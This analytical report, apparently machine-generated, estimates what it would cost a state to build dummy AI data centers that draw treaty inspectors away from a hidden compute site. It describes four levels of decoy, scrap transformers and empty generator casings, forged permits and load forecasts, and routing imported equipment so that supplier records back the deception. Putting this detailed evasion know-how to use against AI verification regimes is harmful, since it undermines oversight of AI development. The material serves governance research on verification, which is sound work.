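# The cost of a convincing dummy AI data center compared with the cost of inspecting it

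## Why a treaty inspector would visit an empty building

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers specialized for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers use them to train AI models, experiment on them and run them for users. Epoch AI, a research organization that maps the largest sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. Engineers usually measure a site's size by its IT power, the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, in megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draw about 10 MW. A site with 100 MW of IT power, the standard example from here on, would hold roughly 100,000 such chips and cost billions of dollars.

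Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have drafted international agreements to limit its development, for instance by capping the computation used to train any one model. States are unlikely to accept such a cap unless they can check that their rivals keep to it. Much of the checking would happen at data centers, because computing hardware is the part of AI that an outsider can most easily find and count. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are physical objects, unlike the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly note that datasets and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses, while high-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings.

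A state that signed such an agreement and intended to cheat would need a hidden site, meaning a real AI data center that breaks the agreement. It could try to conceal that site, and it could also build dummies to protect it. A dummy, or decoy, is a site that the state builds or disguises to look like an AI data center so that inspectors use a visit on it. Whether dummies would be worth building depends on how much a dummy costs, how much an inspection costs, and how much an inspection would strain relations between the states involved.

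No inspection regime of this kind exists as of December 2026. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States abstained (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026), and at the United Nations, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Without such a regime, the figures for a comparison have to come from construction data and from other treaties. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for a whole dummy, so its price has to be estimated by adding up the cost of its parts.

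### Checking declared sites and searching for undeclared ones

Under most of the proposals, owners of large collections of AI chips would declare what they have and what they use it for. Inspectors would then check separately that the declarations are correct and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues take this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

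At a declared site, inspectors know the address and the operator lets them in, but they still have to establish what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech form of verification that could start immediately: inspectors visit, count the chips and install security cameras so that no chips leave unnoticed. More ambitious schemes add power meters or repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match. A state would gain little by declaring a dummy, because inspectors would find the building empty at once, for the cost of a routine visit.

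Dummy data centers matter in the search for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that today's verification methods depend on physical access, so inspectors have to locate the chips before they can rule out misuse. They also expect that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, which could undermine the whole agreement. A state planning a violation would presumably choose the route least likely to be detected. For this reason, Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, and even excellent monitoring of declared sites would not make up for a failed search for hidden ones.

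Some AI chips have no known owner and could be in hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those chips were about as powerful as an H100, a hidden 100 MW site would need a tenth of them.

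Chip records are also the most direct way to counter a dummy. An inspector who could account for every chip would know that none had gone to the suspicious building, and would have no reason to visit it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than hunting for secret data centers. Such tracking would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if it succeeded for new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. A deceiver would then want its dummies standing by that date and, because a large building takes a long time to put up, would probably have to start construction before signing.

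### From a satellite image to a visit

A search starts with signals, meaning anything an outsider can observe that suggests an AI data center, such as cooling units, heat, a substation or server deliveries. Satellite images are a natural source of signals because they require no cooperation from the state being observed. Epoch AI's analysts, who use only public material, look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). They follow a site from when the land is cleared until the roofs are closed, and they search permits and other documents for an address when images alone do not lead them to it. Governments could add sources that the public lacks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests energy data and customs records of key components, along with machine learning to sort the images.

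At 100 MW this first step should be fairly reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can dependably detect data centers above about 10 MW. They caution that this figure rests on a single open study, in which an automated classifier identified every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed the smaller ones. Their estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the buildings, and they do not rule out that a determined state could conceal a site of 10 or even 100 MW.

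The image shows that a building has the cooling and electrical equipment for a large load, but not what the load is for. A steady demand of 10 MW could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. Even a building correctly identified as a data center may not be used for AI, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to other work. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. A building therefore becomes suspicious when it has the right equipment, nobody has declared it, and no other explanation is convincing, and a dummy only has to meet those three conditions.

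The suspicious state would probably ask for clarification before demanding a visit. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous evidence that begins with such a request, which a standing commission of experts from both sides might handle. A focused investigation of the site could follow, and then more intrusive methods than the agreement normally permits. The owner of a dummy could easily answer the request for clarification by saying that the building is an ordinary data center waiting for tenants, which is plausible and hard to disprove by satellite.

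If the answer is unsatisfactory, the next step is a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that one treaty member demands and the inspected state has agreed in advance to accept. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, though they classify these inspections as a measure for monitored facilities. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a somewhat different arrangement for the United States and China. A jointly run secretariat would compare chip records with other evidence and, if something suggested a breach, request "managed access", a visit under conditions that protect the host's unrelated secrets.

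As Scher and Thiergart note, inspecting a data center essentially means finding out whether AI chips are present and what they are doing. Satellite images cannot show this, and neither can the sharper pictures from drones and aircraft, because they all show only the exterior. An inspector inside can see the same day that the halls are empty. This is the basic reason to visit a building that may turn out to be empty, as the tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea were when American inspectors reached them in 1999.

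An inspection shows what is in one building at one time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Chips can be moved, so an empty hall is weaker evidence if the host had weeks of warning. Finding one building empty also reveals very little about the rest of the country.

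Baker and colleagues pair satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, but they treat both as supplements to stronger methods because a state might build underwater or spread its training over many small sites. They place more confidence in whistleblowers and in tracing chips from owner to owner. Dummies would do much less damage to a regime that relied on those methods, since the people who built and guarded an empty hall would know it was empty.

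### The deceiver's two aims

A state might build dummies to drain the inspectors' resources, since each dummy provokes a visit. The cost ratio is the net cost of one dummy divided by the full cost of the inspection it provokes. Net cost is what the deceiver spends minus whatever the site earns or could later be sold for. The full cost of the inspection includes diplomatic damage as well as salaries and flights. A ratio below one favors the deceiver, whether it builds one dummy or fifty, and even if it has no hidden site. But wasting a rival's money helps the deceiver only if the inspectors run out of funds, or if their governments lose patience and stop asking for visits.

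The other aim is to lower the chance that inspectors visit a real hidden site, and here the limit on the number of visits matters more than their price. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so there would have been more suspicious events than visits. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not technical calculations, and inspections at the time also offered opportunities for spying. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

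Suppose those quotas applied to data centers. If inspectors face *n* suspicious sites that they cannot tell apart, one of which is the hidden site, and they visit *v* of them at random, their chance of visiting the hidden one is *v/n*. Without dummies, *n* is one and a single visit finds it. With 20 dummies, *n* is 21, and the chance of finding it in the first year is 14 percent with three visits and 33 percent with seven.

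The price of one inspection matters little here, because the deceiver has to compare the cost of all 20 dummies with the value of keeping the hidden site running. It might rationally pay more for each dummy than a visit costs the inspectors. But even cheap dummies are useless if the inspectors have enough visits to see every site. The protection is also temporary, since inspectors who never visit the same place twice would inspect all 21 sites in three years at seven visits a year, or in seven years at three. That may still be long enough for the deceiver. Baker and colleagues note that developing a leading AI model tends to take multiple months, so the deceiver might need to keep its secret for only a year or two.

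Assuming that inspectors choose sites at random favors the deceiver. In practice they would rank the sites, and a dummy that lacked one important signal would drop to the bottom of the list. The deceiver can respond by improving the dummies or by making the hidden site look more like them, for instance by hiding whichever signals are expensive to fake. Some signals are harder to hide than others, and heat is especially hard because a site that consumes 100 MW must get rid of 100 MW of heat.

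Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 33 arms control treaties and report that states have tended not to invoke challenge inspections against suspected violators backed by a great power. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data leads to an inspection without a government having to accuse anyone. This would remove one obstacle to visiting hidden sites. It would also make dummies more effective at wasting inspectors' visits, because a deceiver that learned what set off the trigger could set it off at will.

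A treaty could prohibit dummies outright. The same database contains seven prohibitions on concealment, all in treaties between two parties, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer no precedent for one in a treaty with many members. A ban would also be hard to apply to a building with a believable commercial purpose.

Dummies are also worth building only if they are better than other ways of cheating. Small sites need them least, because a 1 MW cluster can sit among thousands of ordinary buildings with similar cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that divides 100,000 H100 chips equally among 20 data centers and trains one model across all of them. They assume for illustration that this would cost 30 percent more than using a single site, and they think a state set on violating an agreement could easily afford it. A state with 100 MW to hide would therefore have little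 reason to spend more than roughly that premium on dummies.

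## What a real AI data center costs and what a dummy can leave out

Epoch AI estimates the cost of an AI data center by multiplying its IT power by a fixed price, currently $38 billion per gigawatt (GW). Of that, $26 billion pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion pays for the building, its equipment, the land and utility works such as substations. A site with 100 MW of IT power would therefore cost about $3.8 billion, with $2.6 billion going to servers and networking and $1.2 billion to the rest. A dummy can leave out the servers and networking, which people outside can't see, but much of the $1.2 billion pays for things that are visible.

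Press reports often give a data center's total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, so the 100 MW example would need 120 to 140 MW. The cost per gigawatt is lower when measured against facility power, typically $30 billion.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an older figure, still in circulation, of $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Epoch AI doesn't explain the change, but a difference in units would account for nearly all of it. The $44 billion is per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI now estimates that a site's IT power is 1.14 times the power of its AI servers, which makes the older figure $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Both versions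 also give about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the estimate has probably not fallen much, if at all.

Epoch AI uses the same price per watt regardless of which chips a site holds or when it opens, because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. It does not appear to adjust for location either. For Stargate UAE, a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates, it projects $37.9 billion for 1,000 MW of IT power, which is almost the same as its standard rate. Actual costs vary with the hardware, the discount the buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks.

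Other estimates differ by more than these details would suggest. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50 to 60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably for later generations of chips, which will cost more per gigawatt. If so, the gap comes largely from equipment that a dummy would not contain.

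### Why a tenth of the power is not exactly a tenth of the cost

Epoch AI has also published an itemized cost model for a typical 1 GW site owned by a large American cloud company. It adapted the model from Amelia Michael's earlier model of a 100 MW site and notes that scaling between the two sizes is "not totally linear".

Some of a site's costs are not proportional to its power capacity. A site that needs slightly more power than one substation transformer can supply has to buy two. The cost of a fiber connection depends mainly on its length, and a small site may be as far from the network as a large one. Large campuses also have economies of scale, according to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025), a survey by a company that manages construction projects. This suggests that a 100 MW site costs somewhat more than a tenth as much as a 1 GW site.

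The error is probably small, however. Construction is the largest cost outside the servers, and Epoch AI takes its construction prices from Turner & Townsend's cost index, whose 2025 edition describes a fairly small building of 30 to 50 MW. Michael's model put the annual cost of owning and running a site at $10.8 million per MW, against $8.5 million in the 1 GW version, but Epoch AI changed the type of server and several other inputs at the same time, so the difference is weak evidence of how scale affects cost.

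### What the other $1.2 billion buys

Epoch AI builds up the non-server part of the bill from four items:

- For the facility itself, it averages Turner & Townsend's prices across the main US markets and adds a premium for liquid cooling, which most new AI servers need.
- For substations, it combines sizing rules from the utility Dominion Energy with unit costs from the grid operator MISO.
- For land, it multiplies an average price per acre by the number of acres per MW at 18 large data centers.
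- For fiber, it multiplies distance by a cost per kilometer and adds the equipment at each end.

The facility accounts for most of the total. Turner & Townsend divides the construction cost of American data centers into four categories. The last column below multiplies the whole $1.2 billion by the firm's shares for liquid-cooled buildings, so its dollar amounts are rough estimates, not published prices.

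| Category | Share, air-cooled | Share, liquid-cooled | Approximate cost at 100 MW, liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% | $108 million |
| Mechanical work and equipment, mostly cooling | 22% | 33% | $396 million |
| Electrical work and equipment | 54% | 48% | $576 million |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% | $120 million |

These amounts are slightly too high, because part of the $1.2 billion pays for land and utility works. Turner & Townsend leaves both out of its index, along with site works, professional fees and IT equipment.

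The walls and roof are the cheapest of the four categories. Mechanical and electrical systems make up 81 percent of the cost of a liquid-cooled building. They include the cooling units, generators and transformers that distinguish a data center from a warehouse in a satellite image. A deceiver can put up a large empty building for a small fraction of the full price, but making it look like a data center costs more.

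Not all of that equipment is visible. Bernstein's estimate is more detailed here. Of a total of $3.5 billion for 100 MW, it attributes about 6 percent ($210 million) to generators and turbines, 5 percent ($175 million) to transformers, 4 percent ($140 million) to backup power supplies and 4 percent ($140 million) to cooling. Backup power supplies are mostly indoor batteries and electronics, so a dummy could leave them out. The turbines may be unnecessary too, since Epoch AI's model assumes the site takes all its power from the grid.

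Bernstein's $140 million for cooling is about a third of the $396 million for mechanical work in the table. The most likely reason is that Bernstein, which advises investors in equipment makers, counted only the equipment, while Turner & Townsend's category also covers pipes, pumps and installation. A dummy needs the cooling units on the roof or beside the building but not necessarily the pipes that connect them to the halls, so the lower figure may be the better guide to the cost of its cooling.

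The $1.2 billion is probably a little low for a building started now. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports that Turner & Townsend found a 13 percent rise in American construction costs this year, about three times the average annual rise of the past decade. CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) gives the new index's North American average as $12.06 per watt, which is $1.2 billion for 100 MW before land and utility works. If the new index assumes air cooling, as the 2025 edition did, the usual premium of 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling would raise the cost to about $1.3 billion. Bernstein's estimate is a better check on the index than Epoch AI's, which agrees with the index but also relies on it. Bernstein attributes $2.5 million of the $5.9 million cost of each server rack to physical infrastructure,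 which would be about $1.5 billion at 100 MW.

### What leaving out the chips saves

Epoch AI's figures imply that leaving out the servers and networking would cut the cost of a data center by 68 percent. Bernstein's figures imply a saving of 58 percent. If Nvidia's figure of $50 to 60 billion is right and the servers account for all of the excess over Epoch AI's estimate, the saving would be 76 to 80 percent. Two thirds is a reasonable middle value.

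A deceiving state would also have reason to leave the chips out of a dummy because it needs them for the computation it is concealing at the hidden site. The chips would be hard to replace under an agreement that limits AI.

A dummy site where everything except the servers is real would still cost about $1.2 billion. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 30 percent premium for splitting up a site, which would come to $1.14 billion, so a single dummy would use up the whole premium. Twenty dummies would cost $24 billion, more than six times as much as the hidden site they protected.

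The comparison is less one-sided if the building has a use after the deception ends. Epoch AI converts construction costs into annual costs by multiplying them by 0.13, a factor that reflects a building's long life and the return investors expect. The $1.2 billion then becomes about $156 million a year. Servers wear out or become obsolete sooner, so their factor is 0.24, and the $2.6 billion becomes $624 million a year. Leaving out the servers therefore saves 80 percent of the annual cost. The lower annual figure for the building applies only if the owner can sell it or use it later. Otherwise, the deceiver has to count the full $1.2 billion.

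A state that wanted many dummies would therefore have to find a use for them, build them where construction is cheap, or leave out much more than the chips.

### Construction costs in China and the Gulf

The costs that a dummy can't avoid depend heavily on location. Turner & Townsend's 2026 index covers 62 markets and assumes a standard 60 MW design, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*. The table below gives the index's prices per watt and scales the $1.2 billion baseline by the ratio of each price to the North American average. For simplicity, the scaling assumes that the costs of land and utility works vary in the same proportion.

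| Market | Construction cost per watt | Baseline without servers at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| North America (average) | $12.06 | $1.2 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | $10.80 | $1.07 billion |
| Qatar | $9.80 | $0.98 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $9.20 | $0.92 billion |
| Shanghai | $5.79 | $0.58 billion |

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* supports the low figure for China. It puts construction at $5.5 to 6.5 million per MW there and $8 to 12 million in the United States, and attributes the gap to cheaper labor and faster building. Its central values, $6 million and $10 million, would reduce the $1.2 billion to $720 million, so a reasonable range for China is $0.6 to 0.7 billion. The consultancy McKinsey modeled a 100 MW liquid-cooled AI data center without its IT hardware and found that power and cooling equipment also costs less in China, which it attributes to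 the country's large manufacturing scale. This equipment makes up most of the bill, so a dummy would be cheaper to build in China even at American wages.

The Gulf's advantage is smaller and less certain. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares a hypothetical 100 MW site in the UAE with one in the United States and finds similar total costs. Construction is more expensive in the United States, but energy is cheaper and the natural environment is better suited to data centers. Those American advantages matter most for a running site, so a dummy that used no power would benefit from the UAE's cheaper construction without paying for its more expensive energy. The report treats its estimates as provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE.

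A country with no data center industry might pay much more for its first dummy than for later ones. Lagos entered Turner & Townsend's index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market, because builders there had to set up supply chains and train workers from scratch. A year later it ranked 27th, at $10.50 per watt.

The value of the missing servers also depends on the country. ChinaTalk estimates that servers for a 400 MW site in the United States would cost $5.6 billion, using Nvidia's GB200 systems. In China they would cost $4.2 billion using Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which draw so much power that far fewer fit within 400 MW, or $13.8 billion using Nvidia's H200 systems, if the operator could buy enough. These estimates exclude some equipment Epoch AI counts, and ChinaTalk cautions that hardware prices vary widely and are not public. Even so, servers would probably make up well over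 half the cost of a Chinese site, and as much as 85 percent with H200s. Leaving them out would save at least as large a share of the cost in China as in the United States.

### Four levels of dummy

How much more a deceiver can leave out depends on what the inspectors can observe. The deceiver would want the cheapest dummy that they could not tell apart from a real site. The options fall into four levels, each adding to the one before.

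**Level 1 is a bare shell.** The builder clears the land and builds walls, a roof, a fence and a road, but installs nothing inside. The builder pays for the land, the shell, which is 9 percent of a real data center's construction cost, and part of the contractor's costs. In the free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, the site would look like any data center at the same stage of construction. Sharper commercial images would show that it had no cooling units, generators or substation. It can therefore pass for an unfinished data center, but only for as long as a real one would plausibly remain unfinished.

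**Level 2 adds visible power and cooling equipment.** None of it has to work, so the cooling units could be empty housings with fans on top and the transformers could be scrap. The number of cooling units matters, though, because Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from their type and number and from the number and size of their fans. A dummy with equipment for 20 MW would look like a 20 MW site. Having few backup generators would not give a dummy away. Turner & Townsend notes that AI data centers can sometimes manage with less backup power than ordinary cloud data centers, and Epoch AI finds that the largest ones increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand.

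**Level 3 also draws power and gives off heat.** It needs a working electricity supply and something to consume it, such as banks of electric heaters. The deceiver then has to pay for electricity as well as construction. The deceiver needs this level if the inspectors have thermal images or records from the grid operator. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine whether a data center is operating.

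A builder could reach level 3, for example, by completing a powered shell, a data center with working power and cooling but no servers, for the full $1.2 billion, or by running heaters inside a level 2 dummy and connecting only the equipment the heaters need. The two might look alike from outside, but only the powered shell could later hold servers.

**Level 4 adds imitation servers and staff.** Trucks deliver the racks and people arrive for shifts, so customs officials, neighbors and informants see what they would expect at a real site. The racks contain no AI chips, which should preserve most of the $2.6 billion saving. They would also make an inspection take longer, because a visitor would have to open the cabinets or test the machines rather than just look into an empty hall. However, the deceiver would face more potential whistleblowers.

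## The building, the substation and the grid connection

Epoch AI tells an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage to one the site can use. Cooling equipment is the hardest of the three to fake because a working site gives off heat. The building is easier to copy, and so are the generators and substation, which look much the same in an ordinary satellite photograph whether or not they work.

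### The building

The main building of a real site houses the servers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes it as usually the largest building in its area, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white. Many warehouses also fit that description, but according to the paper, a building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

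A dummy can omit whatever the roof will hide, such as interior walls, fire protection and floors strong enough for heavy racks. The builder still has to lay out the foundations as if for a real data center, because images taken before the roof goes on can show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. This would add little to the cost.

By Turner & Townsend's cost breakdown, the shell and architectural work of a real 100 MW site cost about $108 million in the United States. A plain steel hall of the same size might cost a quarter to a half of that, or $27 to 54 million. This range rests on an assumption about how much a builder could leave out, not on a quoted price. In Shanghai, where construction costs less than half the North American average, the same hall would cost roughly $13 to 26 million. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared data center costs across regions and found that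 construction explains most of the differences and equipment explains little. Building in a country with low construction costs should therefore save more on the hall than on any real equipment beside it.

Land and earthworks are extra. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous online estimate and a weak source, puts the building, site works and land together at $2,500 to $4,000 per kilowatt, or $250 million to $400 million at 100 MW. If that is even roughly right, land and earthworks could cost more than the building. But a state may already own suitable land and can sell or reuse it afterward, so the net cost should be much lower.

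### The substation and its power line

In the United States, a substation usually looks like a gray concrete lot with steel frames, metal bars that carry current, and box-shaped transformers. Elsewhere it may be indoors. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out, and the Federation of American Scientists describes indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to put them under a roof. An indoor substation is easier to copy because it needs only a plain building and some cables, while an open one needs convincing steelwork and transformers.

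Analysts use the size of a substation to estimate how much power a site can draw. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, the local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. The Federation's analyst inferred that another substation of about the same size would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later announcement was consistent with this. The first substation eventually provided 142 MW. One substation of that size would be enough for the 100 MW example, which needs 120 to 140 MW in total.

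Global Info Research's *Global Substation for Data Center Market 2026* gives an average price of $8.8 million for a data center substation in 2025, although dividing its total sales by the number of units gives about $8.0 million. The report includes substations fed at as little as 35 kilovolts, so the average one is probably too small for a 100 MW site. Commonwealth, an engineering firm, writes that a high-voltage substation and its transmission lines can easily cost more than $100 million. A reasonable guess is that the substation alone costs $20 to 30 million and that much of the rest depends on the length of the line. Bernstein's figure of $175 million for transformers is far higher, presumably because it also counts the many smaller ones between the substation and the servers.

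A dummy substation can leave out the copper windings and steel cores that make transformers expensive. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that many American transformers are decades old and near the end of their working lives. A deceiver could sell the copper from a retired transformer and use the empty tank as a casing. With steel frames and a concrete pad, the dummy might cost $2 to 3 million, a tenth as much as a working substation.

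The power line is harder to avoid, because sharp images show the towers leading to a substation, and a substation without a line would look odd. The cheapest solution is to build beside an existing line or substation. The Federation's analyst warns that electrical equipment near a data hall may serve something else. The site of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates had a power company's facility next to it before construction was properly under way.

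### Backup generators

Backup generators, most of which burn diesel, keep the servers running if the grid fails. From above, they look like narrow rectangles in regular rows along the main building. They lack the fans that mark cooling units, and their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.

According to RenewEconomy's *Diesel backup gensets are big winners from the data centre boom*, the strictest uptime standard allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year, which requires a megawatt of diesel backup for every megawatt of demand. *Diesel Generators*, a textbook chapter, puts the typical unit at 1 to 3 MW, so a fully backed-up 100 MW site would need 60 to 70 generators of 2 MW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for 238 generators at one of the large sites Amazon is building for Anthropic. The largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than the strictest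 standard would require, so a dummy with 20 or 30 generators could still be convincing.

Bernstein estimates $210 million for generators and turbines, or $3.0 to 3.5 million for each of 60 to 70 generators. This per-generator figure is an upper limit, because part of the money pays for turbines. A dummy generator could be a steel container with an exhaust pipe and no engine. If each dummy costs $20,000 to $50,000 including its concrete base, which is again an assumption, a full set would cost $1 million to $4 million.

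The copy would also have no fuel. *Diesel Generators* reports that large commercial data centers often plan for at least 72 hours of backup, and that a generator burns 65 to 80 gallons per megawatt-hour. At 120 to 140 MW, 72 hours of backup would require 560,000 to 810,000 gallons. Real generators also need a test run every week and a full-load test every year, which people nearby could hear. A few working generators among the empty containers would reproduce some of that noise.

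| Item at 100 MW, US prices | Real item | Cheapest plausible copy |
|---|---|---|
| Building, without land | $108 million | $27–54 million |
| Substation, without a long power line | $20–30 million | $2–3 million |
| Backup generators | up to $210 million | $1–4 million |
| Total | up to about $350 million | $30–61 million |

Every figure in the last column is an estimate made for this comparison. The building accounts for most of the copy's cost, whereas at a real site the generators may cost more than the building. Imitation electrical equipment adds only $3 to 7 million, so a deceiver would have little reason to build only a bare shell. A deceiver who already had a suitable building would save most of the total.

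The net cost of real equipment may also be lower if the deceiver can use or sell it later. At Epoch AI's annual factor of 0.13, a working substation costs $2.6 million to $3.9 million a year, about as much as building the copy. Resale is uncertain because manufacturers typically make large transformers to order.

### Waiting for transformers and a grid connection

A level 3 dummy draws power, so it needs a working transformer, and the wait for one may matter more than the price. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives an average delivery time of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that switches and protects circuits. pv magazine (2026) cites analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that waits have grown in four years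 from about six months to more than two years. Power transformers in the United States also cost 77 percent more than in 2019, and new factories there will not open until around 2028, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026).

Estimates of generator lead times vary. *Diesel Generators* gives 8 to 28 weeks for manufacturing, or up to 36 weeks when demand is high. Data Center Frontier's *Generac Sharpens Focus on Data Center Power* gives 70 to 90 weeks as the common range and 50 to 60 weeks for the manufacturer Generac. Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues, writing for Hunterbrook Media, report waits of up to 107 weeks from Generac's main competitors, but Hunterbrook's investment fund had bet on Generac's shares. The longer figures are probably closer to what a data center developer faces today, since they come from reports on that market.

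The grid connection can take the longest. Boston Consulting Group, quoted in a University of Florida article, estimates that a data center on undeveloped land takes two to three years to develop, while the grid studies and upgrades usually take four to eight. These estimates mainly reflect American conditions. A country whose government runs the grid could put a dummy at the front of the connection queue, and one with a large electrical industry might get transformers sooner.

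Equipping dummies with working substations could delay real projects. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University study that found the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. Twenty dummies with working substations would tie up enough transformers for 2.4 to 2.8 GW of real demand. If one of them delayed a real 100 MW data center by a year, the data center's owner would waste about $156 million on an idle building, or $780 million if the servers had already arrived, based on the annual costs worked out earlier. Both sums are many times the price of the substation.

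The deceiver might not bear that loss. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, so a state that buys abroad could outbid foreign buyers, including its rival, and shift the delay to them. An agreement to limit AI might also end the shortage. The study attributes up to two thirds of the expected equipment shortfall to data centers, and finds that transformer supply would keep up if demand grew only modestly. A level 2 dummy with scrap transformers would not compete for new ones.

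### Permits, load forecasts and contracts

A real data center leaves records long before it is built. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application can include the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and sometimes blueprints. In its public *Permit to Construct Application for Emergency Generators*, Amazon Data Services asked Maryland for permission to install 99 generators at four planned data centers. Utilities also keep records, including requests for power and forecasts of demand.

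Where the state controls these records, faking them costs almost nothing. An official can issue a permit for generators that will never arrive, or add 130 MW to a regional load forecast. The main expense is making sure the grid's planners know the load is fake, because they might otherwise build real power lines for a customer that does not exist. Faking records is harder where local agencies act independently and publish what they receive. *Diesel Generators* puts the time for a major federal air permit at 12 to 18 months, and some permits also require public notice and comment.

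A dummy should have the records that inspectors would expect of a hidden site, which would be unlikely to apply for a permit in an AI company's name. The deceiver might register the building as a warehouse and let a foreign intelligence service discover an electrical load forecast far too high for a warehouse. Epoch AI finds that the publication of permits varies especially widely outside the United States, so a dummy in a country that publishes few may need no public records at all.

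Inspectors would probably give little weight to paperwork without a building. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that speculative and duplicate applications inflate the queues for grid connections. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, proposed American projects still looking for power total roughly 600 GW, compared with 183 GW for projects with signed construction or supply agreements. A forged application would be one among thousands, and inspectors could check a satellite image before visiting the site.

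Foreign suppliers hold records that the deceiver does not control. 中财网 reports that the United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, so a manufacturer abroad would usually know whether an American site had ordered one. Generator makers such as Caterpillar, Cummins and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold similar records. If the permits for a suspicious building list 60 generators and no manufacturer has an order for them, the building is probably a dummy or its operator bought the generators secondhand. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) recommends using equipment makers' published order books to check announced projects. Published totals would not identify individual buildings, however, so inspectors would need the confidential contracts, which suppliers might refuse to share.

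This check would be much weaker against a state that makes its own transformers and generators, because it could falsify both copies of the record. A deceiver that imports the equipment could order real units in the dummy's name, send them to the hidden site and install scrap at the dummy. The supplier's records would then support the deception.

### How long a dummy takes to become suspicious

Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting. Anyone searching the right area would therefore quickly notice that a builder had cleared the land, but at that stage the images would reveal little about what was being built.

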